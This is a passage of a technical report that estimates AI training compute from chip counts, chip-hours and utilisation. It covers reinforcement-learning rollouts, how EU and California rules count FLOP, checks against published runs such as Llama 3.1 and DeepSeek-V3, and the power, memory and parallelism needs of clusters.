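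Developers often divide the chips into two groups, one to generate rollouts and one to update the model. For Beam, Reflection used up to 8,576 GB300s for generation and 1,920 for training.

### Why generation yields so few FLOP

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to run the whole model for every token. Each time, it reads every active parameter from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition.

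An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and a BF16 parameter takes up two bytes. If the chip generates one text at a time, it can perform at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak rate. Generating many texts together raises this limit, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. About 300 texts would reach the peak rate if reading parameters were the only limit. But the chip also has to store and read intermediate results for attention, which are separate for each text and grow with every token. With long rollouts, these results can use up the chip's memory or memory bandwidth well before it reaches its peak rate.

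*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured an MFU of 3.3% to 9.95% for small audio-language models on one H100, even with efficient software that generated many outputs at once. In Beam's test, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, each chip generated 211 tokens per second in BF16. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, that is 0.4% of the chip's peak rate, or about 4% if the work of reading the prompts is included. The test held the speed at 50 tokens per second for each user. Rollouts don't have to meet that speed, so a developer can generate more texts at once and probably achieve a higher MFU.

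Narrow number formats help generation more than they help pretraining, because the chip has fewer bytes to read. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the 4-bit version produces 4.2 times the output of the BF16 version on the same eight chips and at the same speed per user. The best measured speed-up from 4-bit pretraining was about twofold.

Chips also lose time waiting for slow rollouts. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and about one update in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. If all the chips wait for the last rollout, most of them sit idle. *TIDE* (2026) found that idle and inefficient chip time accounted for 17% to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step.

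Developers can reduce the waiting by continuing to generate rollouts while other chips train on the finished ones. Khatri and colleagues found that this reached nearly the same final performance with less compute. But in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, the training chips still waited for data 75% of the time.

### Utilisation over a whole run

Published MFU figures for reinforcement learning often cover only the training chips. *ThunderSync* (2026) leaves out the operations and chips used for generation. *Planner-R1* (2025) says the MFU reported by VERL, the training software it used, covers only the updates. Applying such a figure to every chip in the cluster would overstate the training compute.

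The division of chips allows a rough estimate for the whole run. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so the cluster performs 8 FLOP for every 6 that the training chips perform. This gives

whole-run utilisation = training chips' utilisation × (8 ÷ 6) ÷ (1 + generating chips per training chip)

Beam had between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for each training chip, so its utilisation over the whole run was about 21% to 27% of the training chips' utilisation. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, which used 20 servers for generating and 8 for training, the formula gives 38%. But its training chips worked only a quarter of the time, which lowers utilisation over the whole run to about 10% of what those chips achieved while working.

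These percentages leave out the processing of prompts and tool results, which would raise them somewhat. But the training chips may be slower than in pretraining, because rollouts are long and training on long texts lowers MFU, as it did for Beam.

Token prices are weak evidence of a similar gap, since they depend on more than utilisation. AI companies often charge about five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, and reading uses the chip in much the same way as pretraining. A reasonable planning estimate is that utilisation over the whole run is a third to a fifth of its pretraining level, but it can be lower still, as it was for Olmo 3.

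### How much hardware time reinforcement learning takes

Published runs differ enormously in size. The table includes *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trained a model to operate a computer.

| Run | Chips | Chip-hours of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA, 17B active parameters | 512 H200 | 61,440 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | H800, a version of the H100 for China | 100,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | GB200 | 100,000 |
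| Beam, 23B active parameters | up to about 10,500 GB300 | up to 7.1 million |

Qwen-CUA's developers split the chips evenly between generation and training. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which reports a run of the same size, describes the training chips as comparatively idle while they waited for rollouts.

Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at only 3.75% of pretraining compute. For Beam, reinforcement learning was the largest use of hardware and may have taken more than twice the chip-hours of pretraining, which took about 3.2 million. According to The Information, xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3.

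### A two-phase example

Suppose the reference case's 32,500 H100s pretrain a model for 90 days and then run reinforcement learning for another 90 days at a quarter of the utilisation.

| Phase | Days | Utilisation | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90 | 40% | 70 million | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 10% | 70 million | 0.25 × 10^26 |
| Both | 180 | 25% on average | 140 million | 1.25 × 10^26 |

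The chip-hours double, but the FLOP rise by only 25%. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the 180-day duration but assumed the whole run was pretraining would estimate 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 60% too high.

The error goes the other way when an analyst estimates the hardware from a model's FLOP total. The next table shows how many H100s it takes to reach 10^26 FLOP if both phases together must fit into 90 days.

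| Share of chip-time spent on reinforcement learning | At a quarter of pretraining's utilisation | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,500 | 32,500 |
| 25% | 40,000 | 41,900 |
| 50% | 52,000 | 59,100 |
| Two-thirds | 65,000 | 81,300 |

A chip count based on pretraining understates how many chips it takes to train a modern model with the same FLOP total. If a developer divides its chip-time as Reflection did for Beam, with roughly two-thirds going to reinforcement learning, the pretraining count is at most half the true number.

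The pretraining count is still useful as a limit. Reinforcement learning yields fewer FLOP per chip-hour, so a cluster too small to reach 10^26 FLOP by pretraining in 90 days can't get there sooner by switching to reinforcement learning. A regulator who wants to cover every cluster that could cross the threshold should base the limit on pretraining.

### What counts toward the legal total

So far the example has counted every useful operation. The European Commission's guidelines do roughly the same for the 10^25 threshold, telling developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. (For models without systemic risk, they include only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.)

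The broad rule counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines do not mention rollouts by name, but the same reasoning would cover discarded rollouts, which are common. Khatri and colleagues dropped every problem on which every attempt got the same score, because comparing those attempts teaches the model nothing. Reflection discarded rollouts that ran past a deadline.

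Developers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, run safety tests and other evaluations, and conduct failed experiments. They may also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score rollouts, and parent models, whose outputs other models learn from in distillation.

Erben and colleagues recommend a narrower test, which counts only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. Work that creates training inputs counts only if the inputs depend on the model's current state. Rollouts therefore count, as does the work of a distillation teacher that supplies its probabilities for each token, though the teacher's own earlier training does not. Ordinary synthetic data does not count because other developers could reuse it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the AI Act's recital, which counts synthetic data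 generation. They also note that a developer may generate 10 or 100 answers for each one it keeps, so the number of samples in a dataset is a poor guide to the compute used to produce it.

Under the same proposal, developers would not have to track techniques in detail if those techniques together used less than 20% of the training compute. In the two-phase example, reinforcement learning uses exactly 20% of the FLOP but half of the chip-hours. If its share of the FLOP were slightly lower, developers could leave nearly half of the chip-hours out of their detailed accounts.

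California's law, which also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, does not mention synthetic data.

The hypothetical model below shows how much these differences matter. Its developer pretrains it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, discards half of the rollouts, and uses another model with 100 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of private training text.

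| Computation | FLOP (× 10^24) | Commission | Erben and colleagues | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating rollouts used in training | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Generating discarded rollouts | 0.5 | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.0 | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
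| Training a reward model | 0.2 | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a parent model for distillation | 10.0 | No | No | Not mentioned |
| **Total that counts** | | **12.5** | **10.5** | **10.5** |

The model is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if only pretraining is counted, but above it under either European method. The operations in the table add up to 22.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the pretraining figure. If the developer published the synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 10.5 × 10^24 without any change to the model. A model ten times as large would cross California's threshold only because the law includes reinforcement learning.

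Generation can take a much larger share of the compute than it does here. For AlphaGo Zero, Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 540 times as many operations as training on the result. Synthetic data for language models can also take a lot of chip time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating and filtering data for Olmo 3's later training stages took about 4.9 million chip-hours on AMD's MI250X.

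The exemption for parent models could remove even more from the total. Reflection used its large reinforcement learning run to train an expert model for reasoning and software tasks, and trained a second expert for conversation and safety. To make the released version of Beam, it took a checkpoint from before either expert's training and trained it to imitate both. Read literally, the Commission's guidelines treat the two experts as parent models, so the compute used to train them doesn't have to be counted, even though it contributed to Beam's capabilities. Beam is probably below 10^25 FLOP either way, but a larger developer could use the same design to leave most of its reinforcement learning out of the legal total.

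## Does the arithmetic match known training runs?

Testing the chip formula on a real run requires two figures from separate records, the chip-hours and the number of operations. The number of operations is calculated from the model's active parameters and training tokens. Dividing it by the number the chips could have performed in those hours at their peak rate gives the utilisation over the whole run. If the utilisation is far outside the range that engineers have measured, at least one of the inputs is probably wrong.

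Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek published them for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI has not disclosed them for GPT-4, so the numbers usually cited come from a leak. Only outside estimates are available for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

| Run | Origin of the figures | Chips | Chip-hours (million) | FLOP | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Developer | 16,384 H100 | 30.84 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% | – |
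| DeepSeek-V3 | Developer | 2,048 H800 | 2.66 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | Leak | 25,000 A100 | 54–60 | 2.15 × 10^25 | 32–35% | – |
| Grok 3 | Outside estimates | 100,000 H100 | 216 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 46% | 23% |
| Grok 4 | Outside estimates | H100s | 246 | 5 × 10^26 | 57% | 29% |

### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, and 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the same total.

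Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours. An H100 performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour at its BF16 peak, so those hours could have supplied 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. Training used 35% of that.

Meta's own MFU figures are higher: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 with texts of 131,000 tokens. Part of the gap comes from lost time, which MFU excludes. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At 90%, an MFU of 41% would average about 37% over the whole run.

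The rest probably comes from attention, which the simple formula partly omits. With sequences of 131,000 tokens, the omitted work adds about two-thirds to the total. Meta's 38% would have been about 23% without it, so Meta seems to have included it. Erben and colleagues' detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP also includes it, and is 37% of the peak over all the chip-hours. The match is a little lucky, since "more than 90%" is imprecise and the model card's hours may include some fine-tuning after pretraining.

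Even detailed FLOP counts for the same model differ slightly. Nvidia's benchmark instructions give 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more per token than the simple formula gives. At that rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta also reported 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the settings and data, and 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. The most common causes were faulty GPUs (148) and GPU memory (72). Software handled nearly all recoveries, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

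Epoch AI's estimate that failures lowered this run's MFU by about one point excludes restarts and planned maintenance. With those included, the loss was nearer four points if effective training time was close to 90%. Heat had a smaller effect. Training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat.

The Llama figures are easy to misuse. Meta's model card also gives a total of 39.3 million chip-hours, but this covers three models of different sizes and would overstate the largest one's compute by 27%. Multiplying 16,384 chips by the 89 days in Epoch AI's list of run lengths gives 35 million chip-hours, 13% too many, possibly because Meta did part of the training on only 8,192 chips. The cluster held about 24,000 H100s, so an inspector who counted all of them would have overestimated the size of the run by about half.

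### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, which is 54 days on the full cluster. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The H800 has the same BF16 peak as the H100, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the hours used, so utilisation was 35%. But DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in FP8, and utilisation was 17% when measured against the FP8 peak.

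An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40% of the BF16 peak would have estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 15% too high. One who had also read that DeepSeek trained in FP8, and applied the same 40% to the FP8 peak, would have estimated 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 times the true figure, so the extra information would have made the estimate worse. For a run twice the size, the second method would give 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, although the true total would be 6.6 × 10^24.

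DeepSeek's chip-hour total may leave out some lost time. The company reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek may have calculated that total from a typical speed instead of adding up the hours in its logs. If so, utilisation over the whole run was somewhat below 35%. The run can't have lost much time to failed training, because DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

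Later training on longer texts added only 119,000 chip-hours and post-training only 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. This total excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it appears to exclude the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning ability DeepSeek distilled into V3.

The two disclosed runs achieved about the same FLOP per GPU-hour, which is partly a coincidence. Llama is a dense model trained in BF16, while DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose faster number format offset its lower efficiency. At either run's pace, 10^26 FLOP would take about 81 million H100-hours, or 37,600 H100s for 90 days, compared with 32,500 in the reference case.

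### GPT-4

The usual figures for GPT-4 come from Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), a SemiAnalysis report. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, gives about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at an MFU of 32% to 36%, and a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

Put into the formula, the lowest inputs give

25,000 × 312 trillion × 7.78 million seconds × 0.32 = 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

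and the highest give 2.4 × 10^25. The reported total is in the middle of that range, which looks like a success for the formula. But it is a weak test. Dividing 2.15 × 10^25 by the cluster's peak output gives 35% for 90 days and 32% for 100, almost exactly the reported MFU range. Whoever produced the MFU figures probably calculated them from the total.

According to the leak, utilisation was low partly because of a very large number of failures, after which OpenAI had to restart from checkpoints. The 32–36% therefore seems to cover the whole run, which would make it comparable with Llama's 35% rather than its 41%.

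SemiAnalysis's later 2024 article on H100 clusters keeps the total and the duration but cuts the chip count by a fifth, to about 20,000 A100s. The same total then requires an MFU of 40–44%. Combining the new chip count with the old MFU would give 1.6 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The leak's cost figure doesn't quite fit either, since $63 million at $1 per A100-hour would mean 63 million hours, or 105 days on 25,000 chips.

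All of these versions put GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP, so the disagreement wouldn't matter to a European regulator. The bigger doubt is whether the leak is right. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" figure because it depends on secondhand reporting. The guide's 90% confidence interval for that category is a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that interval would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though the competing reports differ by far less.

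Other calculations also use the figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month in a 16-bit format. At that rate, the site would pass 10^26 FLOP in about six days. If the GPT-4 figure is wrong, estimates that use it may be wrong too.

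### Grok 3 and Grok 4

In December 2024 or January 2025, Elon Musk wrote that Grok 3's pretraining had taken "10X more compute than Grok 2". Tom's Hardware, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus, its Memphis cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2's training compute at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on training time, available hardware and company statements, so Musk's factor of ten gives 3.0 × 10^26 for Grok 3. The chip formula gives nearly the same result, 3.1 × 10^26, for 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization.

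That is encouraging, but "compute" in Musk's post could mean operations, chip-hours or something looser. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 3 also vary. One of its lists gives 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, labelled "high-precision", while its data on run lengths gives 3.5 × 10^26. Reaching the larger figure with 100,000 H100s in 90 days would require 60% of the BF16 peak, and the smaller figure 46%. Utilisation would be lower if xAI added chips during the run. The site did keep growing, and *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that it held roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s by September 2025.

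Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At the BF16 peak, those hours could have supplied 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so Epoch AI's total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP implies a utilisation of 57%.

A short run on a small cluster can reach that level. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training text, measured 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56% of the BF16 peak, for training that would take 128 chips about five days. But Grok 4's hours include a lot of reinforcement learning on a far larger cluster. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning at a quarter of pretraining's utilisation, as in the earlier two-phase example, average utilisation would be 25% and the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A 1.5-fold gain from using FP8 throughout would raise the total to 3.3 × 10^26, still well short of 5 × 10^26.

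The 57% could result from how Epoch AI made its estimates. It started from what it knew about Grok 3's training resources and assumed a factor by which xAI had scaled them up. Epoch AI warns that the FLOP and chip-hour figures both rely largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague", and that the uncertainty is significant. The 57% is therefore a ratio of two estimates with a common origin, not a measurement. If Grok 3 took 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, then Grok 4 used 14% more chip-hours but 43% more FLOP than the smaller Grok 3 estimate. Extra reinforcement learning should have the opposite effect, increasing chip-hours by a larger percentage than FLOP.

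An FP8 utilisation of 29% would be easier to believe, and xAI may well have trained in FP8. *GPT-4 Tokens* may also assume FP8 when it projects that 8,192 H100s could repeat GPT-4's pretraining in about 55 days, which would require 56% of the BF16 peak or 28% of the FP8 peak. But the chip-hours given for Grok 4 may also be too low, or its FLOP total too high, and we can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. Epoch AI's estimates of the run's cost ($490 million) and electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) don't help, because it calculated both from the same chip-hours.

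The estimate is still good enough to show that Grok 4 was very probably above the American threshold. In a separate analysis of Chinese developers, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. Even 15% gives 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP if the 246 million hours are about right.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is harder to check because two estimates of its training compute fall on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the BF16 peak, those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's list of large models has GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25, apparently inferred from its scores on standard tests. Inference from test scores is the less reliable method here. When Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

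### How large is the error?

The next table applies the formula as someone who didn't know the utilisation would. One column uses the actual chip-hours and assumes 40% of the BF16 peak. The last column uses only the number of chips and assumes the reference case's 90 days. The table also adds the pretraining of Beam, a 2026 model, which Reflection disclosed took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s.

| Run | Operations counted from the model | Estimate from chip-hours | Estimate from chips alone |
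|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 (1.16 times) | 5.0 × 10^25 (1.3 times) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 (1.15 times) | 6.3 × 10^24 (1.9 times) |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 (3.1 times) | 4.3 × 10^25 (13 times) |
| GPT-4, leaked figures | 2.15 × 10^25 | 2.4–2.7 × 10^25 (1.1–1.3 times) | 2.4 × 10^25 (1.1 times) |

With the correct chip-hours, the formula's estimates were about 15% too high for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, within the 30% that the European Commission allows. Its estimate for Beam was three times too high, an error large enough to put a model trained with a third of the European threshold just above it. Beam is very sparse, and Reflection trained it on new hardware with many early interruptions. Three disclosed runs are too few for a reliable average, and none of them is near 10^26 FLOP. A reasonable estimate of the error is 15–20% for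 a well-run model of a familiar kind, and up to threefold for an unusual one.

All of the errors in the table are overestimates, because 40% is a good MFU for a dense model while it is training but a high one for a whole run. Assuming 35% of the BF16 peak over all chip-hours would fit Llama and DeepSeek-V3 almost exactly but still put Beam at 2.7 times its true figure. Neither of Epoch AI's ranges covers all three models. The range it gives as typical of large runs, 30–50%, covers Llama and DeepSeek-V3 but misses Beam by a wide margin. Its lower range, 15–35%, only just reaches Llama and DeepSeek-V3 at the top and slightly misses Beam at the bottom.

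Utilisation is therefore the largest source of error once the chip-hours are known, and a mistake about the number format can double it, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has the details. The hardware formula can still suit regulation, because a developer reporting its own run can measure utilisation, which outsiders have to guess.

The estimate is more uncertain for an inspector who has counted the chips but can't see the logs, because the length of the run is also unknown. DeepSeek-V3 took 54 days and Beam's pretraining took 22, so assuming 90 days would overestimate compute by a further factor of 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 for Beam. With that assumption, the chip count indicates roughly how much training compute the cluster could supply in three months, which may be far more than its owner has used so far.

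## What does a cluster of this size need besides chips?

The estimates so far count only chips. Each chip also needs electricity, cooling, fast links to the other chips, and a server with ordinary processors and network cards. Substations and cooling units are easier to spot than the chips because they stand outdoors.

### Servers, racks and megawatts

H100s usually come eight to a server, so the 32,500 chips of the reference case fill about 4,060 servers. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, of which the chip uses 700. Storage, network switches and other equipment bring the total to about 1,500 watts per chip, according to Patel and Nishball. The cluster therefore needs about 49 megawatts (MW).

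Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so 14,300 chips fill about 200 racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), on its Fairwater data centres, gives about 140 kW per rack, or 28 MW in total. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 MW for eight racks, or 30 MW for 200. The racks contain the slightly faster version of the B200, so about 180 racks would be enough.

| 90 days, 40% MFU, BF16 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
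|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 3,250 | 32,500 | 325,000 |
| Eight-chip servers | 410 | 4,060 | 40,600 |
| Power for H100 cluster | 4.9 MW | 49 MW | 490 MW |
| B200s | 1,430 | 14,300 | 143,000 |
| 72-chip racks | 20 | 200 | 1,990 |
| Power for Blackwell cluster | 2.8 MW | 28 MW | 280 MW |

These figures cover only the computing equipment. By default, Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds about 20% for cooling and other overheads at peak for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40% for others. With these overheads, a building for 10^26 FLOP would need 59–68 MW with H100s or 34–39 MW with Blackwells.

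Anything that lowers the chip count also lowers the power. A year-long run on H100s would need only about 12 MW of computing equipment. With the estimated FP8 speed-up, 9,300 B200s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on about 18 MW. Nvidia's standard design scales to 128 racks (9,216 chips) and beyond, so a developer could order a cluster of about this size ready-made.

### Compared with the largest sites

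The clusters in the table use much less power than the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW, roughly the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The H100 cluster for 10^26 FLOP would use about a twentieth as much power as New Carlisle, and the Blackwell cluster for 10^27 about a quarter as much.

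Meta's Prometheus had the most computing capacity of any site Epoch AI had observed by late May 2026, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The capacity of the largest observed site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A single run using all of Prometheus at the reference case's utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days and 10^27 in about 38. But a data centre of this size can run many jobs at once for different users, and its owner may never give all of it to one run.

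A cluster just large enough for 10^26 FLOP is harder to find than these larger ones. Epoch AI locates data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements, and generally lists one only if its computing equipment will eventually use about 100 MW (less outside the United States). The reference clusters for 10^26 FLOP need half that or less. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some data centres also have few distinctive features visible from above. Amazon's standard building has no obvious external cooling fans and can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. In the reference case, 48,200 Trainium2s reach 10^26 FLOP.

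### Why one chip's memory is not enough

A thousand chips in a thousand offices have the same total peak rate as a thousand chips in a cluster, but they can't train a large model in the same way. The first obstacle is memory.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model on 40 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If the model has N parameters, training takes 6 × N × 40N = 240N² FLOP. With 10^26 FLOP, the developer can train a model with about 650 billion parameters on about 26 trillion tokens.

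During ordinary 16-bit training, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter in BF16
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction that the backward pass calculates
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master copy
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimiser keeps of past gradients

At 16 bytes each, 650 billion parameters need about 10.4 terabytes (TB) of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 130 of them, spread across 17 servers, before the chips store any intermediate results from processing text. The 72 chips in one of Microsoft's Blackwell racks share more than 14 TB, enough for the model with a few terabytes to spare.

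Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and developers can use fewer. Patel and Nishball give a figure of up to 10.8 TB for a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, or up to 6 bytes per parameter. At 6 bytes, the 650-billion-parameter model would need 3.9 TB, the memory of about 49 H100s. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory for the same training compute, because every parameter takes up space whether or not a given token uses it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 500 billion are active, would need 32 TB at 16 bytes each.

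### Four ways to divide the work

Developers split a model and its training text across chips in four main ways. The methods differ mostly in how often the chips must communicate, and this determines which links can carry the traffic.

| Method | What it divides | What the chips exchange | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of text | Gradients | Once per update | Between buildings or groups of racks |
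| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Intermediate results and their gradients | For every small batch, at each boundary between stages | Between servers |
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications | Inside a server or rack |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Tokens and the experts' results | In every mixture-of-experts layer, before and after the experts | Inside a rack or between nearby ones |

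In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. Before each update, they combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. For the 650-billion-parameter model, the gradients take up 1.3 TB in BF16. The groups can also split the parameters, gradients and optimiser state among themselves, as *Agora* (2026) explains, but they then have to send each other parameters too.

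Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes tensor parallelism as the method with the most frequent communication. The chips in a group each multiply part of the same matrix, and none can continue until it has the others' results. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism on the fast links inside a server or rack.

Large runs combine the methods, and multiplying the number of ways each one splits the work gives the number of chips. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 chips with 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism (64 × 8 × 8). Combining moderate splits moves less data than using one very large split.

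Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta kept tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, ran pipeline parallelism between zones, and used data parallelism between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic passed between buildings, where links had an eighth to a third of the full bandwidth.

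A single training step can involve many millions of data transfers, and one late transfer can delay the whole job, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). OpenAI and its partners developed a network protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and avoids broken links within microseconds. Their design splits each chip's network connection into eight slower ones, which lets about 131,000 chips communicate through two layers of switches instead of three or four. That is four times as many chips as the H100 reference case needs for 10^26 FLOP, so the network for that case is expensive but well within current practice.

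### How many chips can work on one run?

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because each update has to finish before the next can begin. Extra chips can split the work within an update, but the batch size limits how much work there is to split. A developer can enlarge the batch, but above the critical batch size the extra text improves each update very little.

For recent language models, Li and colleagues put the critical batch size at tens of millions of tokens. Epoch AI quotes a formula fitted by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size is 17.75 × D^0.47 for D training tokens. For the 26 trillion tokens in the example, this gives about 36 million tokens. The run would then consist of about 720,000 updates, and each could take about 11 seconds if the run had to finish in 90 days.

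Suppose the 32,500 H100s form 250 groups of 130, each with its own copy of the model. Each group would process about 144,000 tokens per update, or 18 texts of 8,000 tokens. With ten times as many chips, the run would take nine days if utilisation held steady. But each group would have fewer than two texts per update, too few to keep every stage of a pipeline busy, so utilisation would fall and the run would take longer. The four-day figure for Prometheus is optimistic for the same reason.

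Latency, the delay before a message arrives, sets a second limit. Faster links can carry more data at once, but they can't remove this delay. In Epoch AI's simplified model, chips using tensor parallelism communicate after each of two matrix multiplications per layer, in both the forward and the backward pass:

minimum time per update = 4 × number of layers × latency

With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. The 720,000 updates in the 650-billion-parameter example would therefore take at least 52 minutes, however many chips the developer had. Batch size and bandwidth would limit the run's speed long before latency did.

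Larger models need more updates, so latency matters more at higher training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that moving data would begin to lower utilisation significantly in three-month runs above about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's account of the same work puts this point at 2 × 10^28 FLOP and an absolute "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The second figure comes from the latency formula with a batch of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter. Under those assumptions, the largest model that could finish training in three months would have about 400 trillion parameters.

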